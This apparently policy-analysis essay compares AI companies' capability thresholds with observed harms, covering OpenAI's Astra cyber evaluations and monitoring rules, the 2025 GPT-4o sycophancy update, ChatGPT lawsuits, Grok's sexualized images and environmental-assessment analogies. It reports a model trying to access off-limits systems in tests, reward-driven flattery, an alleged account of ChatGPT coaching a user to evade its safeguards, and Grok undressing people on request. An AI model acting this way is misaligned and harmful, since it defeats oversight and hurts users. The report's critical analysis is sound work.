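On August 7, while the incident was still under review, OpenAI warned in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the break-in. It had reached this conclusion the night before. Like Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, OpenAI began to act before it was sure the model had reached the threshold.

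By September 1, OpenAI was sure. Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both. This is strong evidence of the ability that Critical describes, though going from these two systems to the "many" critical systems in the definition requires some extrapolation.

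The table shows what OpenAI did at each stage.

| 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| July | Hugging Face and OpenAI disclose the break-in | Paused some advanced training for two weeks after the incident; deactivated the prototype |
| August 7 | OpenAI can't rule out Critical for Astra | Paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements; began monitoring all of Astra's work with tools |
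| August 18 | OpenAI describes wider changes | Required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol |
| August 28 | New requirements are in place | Restarted a large training run that it had held back |
| September 1 | OpenAI finds that Astra meets Critical | Planned a release with stronger safeguards and limited access to the most advanced cyber abilities |

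OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Staff aim to get an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging something worrying. If they can't show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the work.

### A framework under revision

OpenAI also concluded that its framework needed to change. The existing framework mainly covers what a model can do and whether it is safe to release, but the break-in happened during a test and involved a model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework to connect its safeguards across training and deployment, and to take better account of the environments in which models operate. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) and Constantin described the change more strongly, as a rewrite.

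OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework by early December. In late September, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was still working on a framework to codify such practices. Its *Safety* news page listed no new Preparedness Framework between October 7 and November 9.

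OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, comes closest to the change OpenAI promised in August, because it is organized by the stages of a model's life, from containment during research to protection against misuse after release. But it does not carry the framework's name, and OpenAI still rates its models on the old scale. For several months, OpenAI has been applying thresholds from a document it considers inadequate, along with newer rules announced in separate posts. This is probably safer than following the old document alone, but it makes OpenAI's commitments harder for outsiders to identify.

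### The attacks of autumn 2026

Most of the AI-assisted attacks on record were very different from the Hugging Face incident. On November 24 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, the government agency that advises on computer security, reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026), attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models, which anyone can download, or with illicitly resold access to commercial ones. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the agency did not consider them novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

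Figures from Japan suggest how large the increase may be. The country's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorized access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). In the spring, it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than 7 a day. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI, but the regulator counts all breaches by unauthorized access, whether or not AI was involved.

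The number of known software flaws has grown too. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

The steady share is good news in one respect, because AI hasn't made the typical flaw more likely to be exploited. But the total number of flaws has grown so much that, at 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of those recorded in 2026, more than twice as many as in 2025. This means more work for defenders, who also have to work through the other 98.6% because they often can't tell in advance which flaws attackers will choose.

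### Are the thresholds looking for the wrong attacks?

OpenAI watches for novel attacks on hardened targets, but these figures suggest that the observed rise came from ordinary attacks on ordinary targets, only faster and in greater numbers. This criticism is largely right for the Critical threshold. If good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks, most of the victims were not hardened, and attackers did not need anything like Astra's abilities to attack them.

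High matches the observed harm much better, because it is explicitly about scale. OpenAI released its first model at that level in February, and the British agency dates the rise from September. If High is read as a warning that attacks would soon become cheaper and more numerous, it came about seven months before the rise, which is what a company should want from a threshold. But this is only one case, and there is no evidence that the models OpenAI rated High caused the rise.

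The bigger difficulty may be that a threshold applies only to the company's own models. Even if OpenAI defines High perfectly and rates every model correctly, an attacker can still download an open model that nobody monitors. Resold access is a little different, because the attacker uses a commercial model through an account that someone else owns or opened. The company can do something about this, but mostly it needs to know who its customers are. It can use a capability threshold to decide how strictly to check them, but the threshold does little to identify a reseller.

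The New York and California laws also set a minimum severity of harm, which few if any of the breaches reported in Japan would meet on their own. OpenAI's definition of severe harm would let it add small attacks together, but its cyber thresholds are based on what a model can do, so no number of breaches would move a model from one level to the next.

This arrangement is defensible because it lets AI companies concentrate on the attacks that their customers' own precautions won't stop. Organizations can already protect themselves against most ordinary attacks by installing updates and controlling who has access to what. They have far less protection against an attack that exploits a flaw nobody knew about, and restricting the model may be the only thing that helps.

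OpenAI has more or less adopted this division of labor. In October, its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* said that AI was changing "the speed, scale, and economics of cybersecurity", which describes the autumn attacks better than the definition of Critical does. OpenAI asked governments to require AI developers, the firms that host models, and users to secure the systems they control, and to deal with decades-old problems such as insecure software and underfunded maintenance. It did not propose a new threshold. The weakness of this approach is that many organizations have long failed to fix these problems, and the attacks happened even though existing advice would have prevented nearly all of them.

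### The institute's December tests

The defense also depends on the harder attacks being a real prospect. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published evidence that they are in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 1, 2026). It tested both models on a hardened, simulated company network in which it had not planted any way in. Both compromised the network without human help in every run they completed, and both did original security research to do so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The institute considers the result consistent with a Critical rating for both models.

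The conditions favored the models. Their safeguards were off, a setup mistake gave them more initial access than the institute had intended, and nobody was defending the network. A real company might notice the intrusion and respond. Still, progress has been very fast. The first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network did so only in April.

GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded on the harder network, yet it took part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The comparison is imperfect because a more capable prototype also took part and may have done the difficult parts. Even so, failing a test establishes little about how much harm a model could do, since a model that can't get into the hardest network a tester has built may still be able to harm a company with typical defenses.

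The cost matters as much as the success rate. At $168, almost anyone who could use such a model without its safeguards could afford an attack that used to require a skilled team. If cheap open models reach this level, attackers could carry out novel attacks on hardened targets in high volume, and the distinction between these and high-volume attacks on ordinary targets may not last. In that case, the Critical threshold will have covered the right kind of attack somewhat before the harm occurred.

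### Attacks that nobody saw

The record of attacks can't show whether the thresholds match the harm, partly because it leaves out the attacks that safeguards prevented. Attackers in the autumn relied on open models and resold access. They may have done so because those were cheap and good enough, or because safeguards on the best commercial models had driven them elsewhere. If the safeguards did drive them elsewhere, the thresholds are part of the reason there were no novel attacks on hardened targets, and the lack of such attacks is not evidence that the thresholds cover the wrong risks.

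OpenAI's own tests give some support to the idea that safeguards matter. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt were independent and had the same 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of ten would succeed is

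1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

or about 59%. Attempts are not really independent, and OpenAI has other layers of protection, including automated filters and closer watch over high-risk accounts, so the true figure could be far lower. But these are still measurements of safeguards in a test. Nobody has a count of the attacks they have stopped, or of how many of the people they stopped then did the same thing with an open model.

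It is also hard to tell how much of the rise AI caused. Break-ins don't usually leave a record of the tools used, so investigators may have to infer AI's involvement from the speed or volume of the activity. But human attackers have long used ordinary automation to work quickly and at scale. More organizations may also have reported breaches in the autumn because AI attacks were in the news. The jump in Japan seems too large for reporting habits to explain all of it, and the British agency's findings also suggest that part of the rise is real, but neither measures how much damage would not have happened without AI.

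The Critical threshold changed how OpenAI acted, whatever its effect on attackers. The August warning led OpenAI to pause Astra work that lacked adequate controls, monitor all of the model's tool use, and delay parts of its development and release. Less changed at Anthropic when it met its threshold for automated research.

However, the threshold did not prompt all of OpenAI's precautions that summer. OpenAI attributes the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face incident, and the new monitoring rules also apply to models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, whose rating never changed. In a test that OpenAI designed after the incident, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to access off-limits systems in 56% of cases, while Astra, the more capable model, never did. A capability rating would have ranked Astra as the greater risk, because it measures what a model can do,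 not what it is inclined to do. OpenAI had the means to run such a test before July but did so only after the break-in at Hugging Face.

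## Which harms fall outside the categories, and what happened with them?

Capability thresholds are designed for models that can do something new and dangerous. Much of the harm that people have blamed on AI since 2025 came from models doing fairly easy things, such as agreeing with a user or editing a photograph, for very many people. The companies had usually considered these harms and sometimes had a test for them, but no capability threshold applied.

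### The over-agreeable update of April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began to roll out an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning overly agreeable. It flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, staff could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday they began to restore the earlier version, which took about a day.

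OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company made before releasing a sycophantic model update. Before a launch, staff test a model's mathematics, coding and conversation. They also run safety tests that can block the launch. At the time, these were mostly about direct harm by a malicious user, although some covered questions about suicide and health. A small group of users had tried the update and liked it. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy for a while, but none of its release tests measured it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because the numbers looked good.

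The numbers looked good partly because of Goodhart's law. OpenAI had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. The trial with users measured much the same thing as the new reward, so it was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy.

The safety tests mostly assumed a user who wanted to do harm, but here the user was the person at risk, and nobody intended any harm.

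Afterward, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that behavioral problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a launch even if the only evidence was a rough proxy or testers' impressions. This is nearly the opposite of its rule for Tracked Categories, under which a risk qualifies only if OpenAI can measure it well.

### Suicide and delusions in the lawsuits

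On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight US states sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They allege that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others, according to Associated Press' *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT at times discouraged teenagers from confiding in their parents. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that Florida had sued in June and that dozens of private suits are under way.

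The states still have to prove these claims. OpenAI replies that it has built protections for young people that many other AI products lack, and that no system can be perfect. The alleged events may all predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. The states say it is far from clear that the current product is less dangerous, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media found that some of the new protections don't work as intended.

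OpenAI had long had baseline tests for suicide and self-harm, but no capability threshold covered them. In September 2025 it began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to models that apply its safety guidelines more consistently, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025). The next month it released a version of its default model retrained with help from more than 170 clinicians.

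It will be hard to establish how many deaths ChatGPT caused, if any. A transcript shows what the model wrote to someone, but not what that person would otherwise have done. The states have chosen a somewhat easier case to prove by suing under consumer protection laws. They argue in part that OpenAI misled the public about how well it tests ChatGPT, and a court could presumably accept that without deciding why any particular person died.

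### How rare harms add up

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had 1.2 billion weekly users. Suppose that ChatGPT seriously harms one user in a million each week. The rate is invented, but the multiplication shows what it would mean:

1,200,000,000 × (1 ÷ 1,000,000) = 1,200 people a week

1,200 × 52 = 62,400 people a year

Environmental assessors call harm that builds up like this a cumulative effect. No single event would come near the threshold of fifty deaths or serious injuries in the New York and California laws. OpenAI's threshold of thousands of casualties doesn't require a single event, so these harms could exceed it within weeks. They might still not meet OpenAI's other criteria, because people also got dangerous advice in 2021 and OpenAI could remedy the problem by retraining the model.

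A trial before release would probably miss a harm this rare. If *n* people use the model for a week, the chance that at least one of them comes to serious harm is about

1 − *e*^(−*n* ÷ 1,000,000)

With 100,000 people, the chance of at least one case is under 10%, and reaching 95% takes about three million people. Even if a case occurred, staff would have to find it and recognize the model's part in it. After a full release there would be about 170 cases a day, but they would be scattered across hospitals and families worldwide, with nobody counting them.

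OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) uses the company's own traffic to estimate the share of users who show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week. The table applies those rates to the number of users in September 2026, though the rates may have changed by then. The last column gives the share of replies that met OpenAI's standards on sets of difficult conversations.

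| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People a week at 1.2 billion users | Score of GPT-5 before and after the October 2025 update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 840,000 | 27%, then 92% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 77%, then 91% |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.8 million | 50%, then 97% |

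The 0.15% rate does not show that ChatGPT harmed any of these 1.8 million people. Many people would think about suicide whether or not they had a chatbot, and some turn to one because they are already in distress. As with uplift, the model's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what would have happened without it. If ChatGPT led one in 10,000 of these people to a harm they would otherwise have avoided, and two in 10,000 to help they would not otherwise have sought, it would harm 180 people a week and help 360. OpenAI would report the same rate if ChatGPT instead harmed 360 and helped 180.

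OpenAI warns that the rate is also sensitive to small errors. If its system flagged one in a thousand unaffected users, about two thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms. The system also misses people, including those who plan suicide without saying so.

We also can't multiply 1.8 million by the 9% of replies that fell short in the test, because OpenAI chose test conversations that were likely to go wrong. The standard is also a little imprecise, since clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

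The rates still show how many people a small change in the model's behavior could affect. If an update made the model respond badly to one more in every hundred of these people, that would be 18,000 more people a week.

### The images made with Grok

On December 31, 2025, Elon Musk posted a picture of himself in a bikini, made with the chatbot Grok. Users of Musk's social network X can ask Grok's public account there to alter photographs, and many then asked it to undress women and children. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. The New York Times conservatively estimated that at least 1.8 million of these were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit, used a broader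 method and estimated just over three million sexualized images of men, women and children.

The estimate for children is less certain than people who repeat it tend to suggest. The center examined a random sample of 20,000 images, found 101 sexualized images of children and extrapolated to more than 23,000. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, though even the lower figure would be a very serious harm. The center also counted images of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualized, so some may not meet a legal definition of child abuse material. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, nevertheless writes of "at least" 23,000 such images.

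xAI (2025), the company that made Grok, had updated its safety framework on December 30, the day before Musk's post. Its two risk categories were malicious use and loss of control. It promised heightened safeguards against requests linked to large-scale violence, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and major cyberattacks. It also gave two numerical conditions for release. Grok had to answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and be dishonest less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. A model could meet both conditions and still undress a child on request.

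The framework did have a basic rule that models should decline requests showing clear intent to commit crimes that risk severe harm to others. It also said Grok's public account helped with safety because xAI could watch how people used it and respond quickly. X limited image-making to paying users on January 8, and about a week later said it would no longer let people use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Conger and colleagues wrote on January 22 that Grok's separate app and website still let people make sexual content in private.

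A capability threshold would probably not have helped, because software for faking nude pictures had existed for years. Conger and colleagues mention an older website that hosted 43,000 sexual deepfake videos at its peak in 2023. On X, anyone could request an image in one sentence, and Grok would immediately publish it to a huge audience. The number of images rose 14-fold within days of a popular post, and Grok's abilities probably did not change much in that time.

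The European Union's Digital Services Act did have a suitable category, since it requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create, including those from illegal content. According to Vergnolle, X never assessed Grok in its three annual reports, and in one of them it rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it was part of X's service or a related system. That is a legal opinion, and the European Commission is still investigating. If Vergnolle is right, X set the scope of its assessments too narrowly, and a new category would not have fixed that.

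Regulators and courts have established very little so far. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5, opened an investigation a week later, and had still made no finding of a breach by October 14, when it narrowed the case to illegal content (Ofcom, *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies on November 23. Virginia alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards and promoted a "spicy mode" to win users (Rankin, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, 2026). SpaceX's AI subsidiary, one of the defendants, responds that it tightened protections promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool.

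The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people took effect in early December 2026 and applies however capable the model is. By contrast, xAI (2026) did not add sexual images to its main risk domains when it revised its framework in June. xAI says only that it may assess other risks where relevant.

### The flagged account in Tumbler Ridge

On February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia (Ali, *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). The attack included a mass shooting at the town's secondary school. The shooter had used ChatGPT. In September the province sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company had flagged the shooter's conversations but failed to warn the police (Tech Times UK, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*, 2026).

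What ChatGPT wrote in those conversations is less certain. The magazine Mother Jones published an account in which ChatGPT told the shooter how to get around its safeguards by presenting violent questions as fiction. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) calls the exchanges alleged and notes that the magazine's article does not describe its sources.

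Eight deaths are far below the severity floors in the laws and in OpenAI's framework. The dispute is instead about whether a flagged account met OpenAI's threshold for telling the police, which applies to a person rather than a model. If the province is right, OpenAI noticed the danger, but its rule was wrong or staff misapplied it.

Such a rule is hard to set well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI flags one user in 100,000 each week for violent content, and that one in 10,000 of those flagged is really planning an attack. With 1.2 billion users, that is 12,000 flagged accounts a week and about one planned attack. If OpenAI reported everyone it flagged, the police would get 12,000 leads a week, nearly all about harmless people such as novelists and angry teenagers. If it reported only the few most alarming users, it might miss the attacker. A company can accept many false alarms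 in its tests for biological weapons, but a false alarm here can send the police to an innocent person's home.

Despite the difficulty, OpenAI's decision in this case may have been unreasonable. If the flagged conversations contained a specific plan with a named target, they would have deserved a report under almost any rule. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized publicly. The province alleges that OpenAI promised safety reforms after the shooting and never delivered them.

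### What incident databases count

Incident databases collect reports of harm from AI, and companies could in principle use them to find what their categories miss. The incident monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has at least two entries for the Grok images, both dated January 23, 2026. OECD's *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images* (2026) describes three million images made in 11 days. OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) describes the same images.

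Counting entries therefore gives two incidents, although there was one wave of abuse, with about three million images and an unknown number of people in them. An event in which one person was hurt could also get two entries. Totals from such a database are a poor measure of how much harm AI does, and they could rise because of more harm or more reporting.

The entries' dates suggest that events get into the databases through news coverage. Most of the images appeared between December 29 and January 9, but both entries are dated the day after the New York Times published its estimates. Databases that draw on news are more likely to include events that are public, dramatic and easy to describe. Researchers could count the images Grok posted publicly on X, but not those people made privately in Grok's app. Most of the 62,400 people in the earlier example would never appear in a database.

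The databases and the frameworks overlap little because the databases record past harms, while the frameworks mostly cover disasters that have not happened. The number of entries alone doesn't show that companies are preparing for the wrong things. An AI-assisted biological attack with mass casualties has no entries because nobody has carried one out, but it could still be the largest expected harm.

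The databases are better evidence that a company should reconsider a harm it left out. xAI now lists them among the sources for its risk analysis. But companies seem to have no rule for when such evidence should lead to a new category. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that companies generally fail to define processes for detecting emerging threats. All of them scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

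### Harms with no single event or culprit

Some harms would not appear in an incident database even if reporting were perfect, because there is no incident to report. If AI gradually puts people out of work, leaves them with fewer shared facts to argue from, or takes over decisions they used to make, nobody can identify when it happened or which model caused it.

Suppose ten companies sell equally good models, and employers use them to replace most of the people in some occupation. If one company withheld its model, employers would switch to the other nine, and hardly any jobs would be saved. Each company could correctly conclude that its own model makes almost no difference, even though together the models replaced most of the workers. OpenAI partly avoids this problem by comparing against the tools of 2021, which captures what frontier AI as a whole adds. But OpenAI also requires the harm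 to be immediate or impossible to remedy, and unemployment that rises over a decade is probably neither.

The number of jobs lost also depends on wages, laws, customers and how quickly firms reorganize, so a test at release can't measure it. The same model could displace more people in its third year than in its first without becoming any more capable.

How much of this is harm is also debatable. Translators who lose work are worse off, but people who could never afford a translator are better off. An AI company has no particular right to weigh these interests, and many people would object if it withheld a useful model to protect jobs. Governments can use taxes, retraining and compensation, which seem a better response than a capability threshold. They would still need information about how people use AI at work, much of which the companies hold.

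The loss of shared knowledge is harder to measure. The GPT-4o update, which told many people they were right, was a fast version of it. OpenAI noticed within days because it could compare the new version with the old one. If models became slightly more agreeable every year, each would look normal beside the last, and people's beliefs might also drift apart for other reasons. OpenAI has dropped persuasion from its categories, and xAI's December 2025 framework says only that the company is exploring tools to help people assess information.

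The gradual loss of human influence differs from the loss of control described in the frameworks because it can happen while every model follows its instructions. A bank might let AI decide on loans because it makes fewer errors, and a ministry might let it draft rules because it is faster. Each could reverse its own decision. But if enough institutions do this, people may lose the skills to take the work back and the bargaining power that came from being needed. Tests for disobedience or deception would not detect this loss.

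Thresholds for slow, collective changes are possible. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is partly about the pace of progress rather than the ability of one model. But METR could estimate that pace only roughly, even for one company and with access to internal data. Measuring how much influence people have lost over an economy would be far harder, and no single company could decide what to do about the result.

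### What the other processes can stop

AI companies reply that they handle many of these harms in other ways. Usage policies prohibit certain uses of a model, and a company can close the account of someone who breaks them. Behavior rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describe how a model should respond. Companies also use product tests to compare a new version with the old one before and after launch.

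For small and frequent harms, withdrawing an update or retraining a model often works better than a threshold would. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within about five days of beginning its release, without having to show that a catastrophe was close. The October 2025 retraining reduced replies that fell short of OpenAI's standards by an estimated 65% to 80% in real conversations about psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance. A threshold that only delays or permits a release is a poor way to make such improvements. If OpenAI had withdrawn ChatGPT until it handled every such conversation well, many people might have lost a source of support.

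However, a rule is weak without a test. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI launched the update. A test is also less useful if no result would stop a release. Before the update, OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination (making things up) more to track progress than to block launches. It has since promised to treat such behavior as a reason to block a launch, but it hasn't specified a failing score, so outsiders can't tell which results would stop a release. An earlier version of GPT-5 scored only 50% on the difficult conversations about emotional reliance, and it was already in use when OpenAI published the score.

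Outsiders can also force changes, but slowly. In August 2026, Meta agreed to stronger child-safety measures on Facebook and Instagram in an $18 billion settlement, according to the Associated Press. The states had begun coordinated litigation against the company in 2023.

Two harms now receive some formal treatment. In October 2025 OpenAI added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its baseline safety tests for future models. It had an estimate of how common emotional reliance was and a scored test for it, but announced no threshold that would stop a release. Google DeepMind's framework now includes a capability threshold of this kind for harmful manipulation, although the company still calls it exploratory and has not settled how to measure manipulation.

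OpenAI could have tested for emotional reliance earlier, because it was already researching the subject when it launched the GPT-4o update in April 2025. But it had not made that research part of its release process, and it did not make emotional reliance a standard test until six months after the failed launch.

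## What does environmental impact assessment show about thresholds and harm?

Environmental regulators have used categories and thresholds to represent harms for more than fifty years, long enough for researchers to check some of the results. For example, an auditor can measure the oxygen in a reservoir years after the dam was built. Environmental impact assessment began in the United States with the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which became law in January 1970. Federal agencies wrote more than 10,000 full assessments in the following decade. The European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, adopted a directive with the same purpose in 1985.

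### From screening to follow-up

An assessment starts with screening, which decides whether a project needs a full assessment. In the US, types of action that normally have no significant effect, such as routine repairs, get a "categorical exclusion" and need no further assessment. For other actions, an agency writes a short environmental assessment if it expects no significant effect or doesn't know whether there will be one. It has to write a full environmental impact statement only if it expects significant effects. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported an official estimate that about 95% of reviews were categorical exclusions and fewer than 1% were full statements.

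The European directive has two lists instead. Projects on the first list, such as sewage works big enough for 150,000 people, always need an assessment. For projects on the second list, such as peat extraction and new forestry, each country can decide case by case or set thresholds.

The next step is scoping, in which assessors choose which effects to study, over how large an area and how far into the future. They then predict how conditions with the project will differ from conditions without it, and propose mitigation (measures to avoid, reduce or make up for the damage). The step after that is the significance determination, a judgment about whether a predicted effect is serious enough to matter for the decision.

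The authority then approves or refuses the project. A US agency does not have to refuse a project that it finds would cause serious harm. *Removal of National Environmental Policy Act Implementing Regulations* (2026), a rule from the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that advises agencies on the act, states that NEPA "does not mandate particular results". Assessors often skip the last step, follow-up, which measures the project's actual effects.

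AI companies' frameworks have a similar structure to environmental assessment. A capability threshold works like screening, picking out the models that need stronger treatment. Deciding later that safeguards have made a model safe enough to release resembles a significance determination. Environmental assessment has had trouble with both steps.

### Ireland's bogs

Ireland screened several kinds of project by area alone. Peat extraction needed an assessment at 50 hectares or more, land reclamation at 100, and new forestry at 70. The government had lowered the forestry limit from 200 hectares in 1996. Area is an attractive proxy because anyone with a map can check it and a developer can hardly dispute it.

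The European Commission, which enforces the directive, took Ireland to court. In *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the European Court of Justice ruled that a country may not set thresholds by size without also considering a project's nature and location, because even a small project can do serious damage in a sensitive place. The court's main example was forestry on active blanket bog, a type of peatland. Foresters have to plough, drain and fertilize the bog before planting, which destroys it for good, and they can do this on far less than 70 hectares.

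A project can also start below a threshold and grow past it after the point at which screening could have stopped it, as happened at Clonfinane bog in County Tipperary. Peat extraction began there in 1994 on less than the threshold of 50 hectares, although an official report had already proposed the site for a nature reserve. By the time somebody asked in 1996 whether the work needed an assessment, it covered more than 50 hectares. Ireland did not dispute that none of the country's peat projects had ever had an assessment.

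Ireland made arguments that AI companies might recognize. It first argued that the Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds. The court replied that the wording of the rules was itself defective, so nobody had to wait for the rules to cause damage. Ireland also argued that other laws already protected sensitive sites. The court rejected this because the directive makes no exception for such sites.

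The third argument, about cost, was better. Irish families have long cut turf for their own fires, and an assessment would cost more than the turf is worth. Requiring one for every small plot would end the tradition without saving much bog. The court largely dealt with this problem by suggesting that a country could set different thresholds for different kinds of project and location. Ireland could then have kept a generous limit for ordinary land and set a very low one for rare bogs.

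The Commission lost on one point, which involved by far the largest area in the case. It said intensive sheep farming was seriously degrading 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland. The judges accepted that sheep farming had grown without restraint and might damage the environment, but the Commission had not shown that it was a "project", and the directive covers only projects. The damage came from many farmers who each kept a few more sheep, so there was no single proposal to assess.

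Irish practice has since changed. According to a parliamentary answer published by the Oireachtas (2024), any project may need an assessment because of its nature, size or location. Ireland still has thresholds, but Fieldfisher Ireland's *Report on Thresholds and Criteria* (2025) also covers a system of case-by-case examination.

### Splitting a project to stay under the limit

The court's second objection was that developers could divide a large project into small ones. Ireland's forestry rule tried to prevent this by adding any neighboring land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years, but it didn't add land planted by anyone else. Pettigo Plateau, a blanket bog on the border with Northern Ireland, covers about 2,097 hectares. Thirty developers could each have planted 69.9 hectares:

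30 × 69.9 = 2,097

They could have covered the whole bog without a single assessment.

Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in the Burren, an expanse of bare limestone in County Clare with rare plants and many ancient remains. A survey found 59 recent reclamation sites, where farmers had typically bulldozed the rock and sown grass. The sites covered 256 hectares in total and averaged a little over 4 hectares each, far below the 100-hectare threshold. Ireland correctly replied that this was under 1% of the Burren, but 31 of the sites were in areas that the state itself had proposed to protect, so the percentage understates the loss. Farmers would have produced the same result without trying to evade the threshold or even knowing about it.

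It is hard to say how common deliberate splitting is. The Commission admitted it had trouble finding evidence about projects below the thresholds, unsurprisingly, since nobody has to assess them. The European Union's guide to its court's rulings, *Environmental impact assessment of projects* (2022), has a section on splitting, so the question has evidently kept coming up, but a collection of court cases can't show how often splitting happens.

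Researchers could estimate how developers respond to a threshold by counting projects on either side of it. If developers ignored a 70-hectare threshold for forests, there should be about as many plans for 65 to 70 hectares as for 70 to 75. A cluster of plans at 69 hectares would show that developers were responding to the threshold. It would not prove harm, because a developer who cuts a planned forest on a bog from 75 hectares to 69 plants fewer trees there. The problem arises when the same developer submits two more plans for 69 hectares, because each is below the threshold but their combined area is well above it.

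The level of a threshold also matters. The Pembina Institute, a Canadian energy think tank, estimated what would escape federal assessment if Canada screened projects by their greenhouse gas emissions. Raising the limit from 50,000 tonnes to 75,000 would exempt another 0.5 to 1 million tonnes of new emissions a year, and raising it to 500,000 would exempt another 1.5 to 2 million. The institute thought these figures were probably too high. If the proportions are right, though, a 50% rise in the limit would exempt a third to a half as much as a tenfold rise, because so many projects are just above the lower limit.

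In British Columbia, the legal group West Coast Environmental Law (2019) studied cases including a quarry, a hydroelectric scheme and a pit for fracking sand, and recommended stronger thresholds based on impact. Such thresholds would track harm more closely, but they would be harder to apply at the screening stage. An official can read a quarry's planned output off an application form, but the assessment itself is supposed to determine the quarry's effect on a salmon stream.

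### When an effect over the limit is "not significant"

A threshold can also fail after screening, when assessors decide what a result means. *The insignificance of thresholds in Environmental Impact Assessment* (Clarke Murray, Wong and colleagues, 2018) reviewed ten recent assessments from British Columbia. Assessors used numerical thresholds for fewer than 10% of the things they assessed, such as a fish population or air quality. Some predicted effects exceeded the thresholds, but assessors still judged all of these effects not significant.

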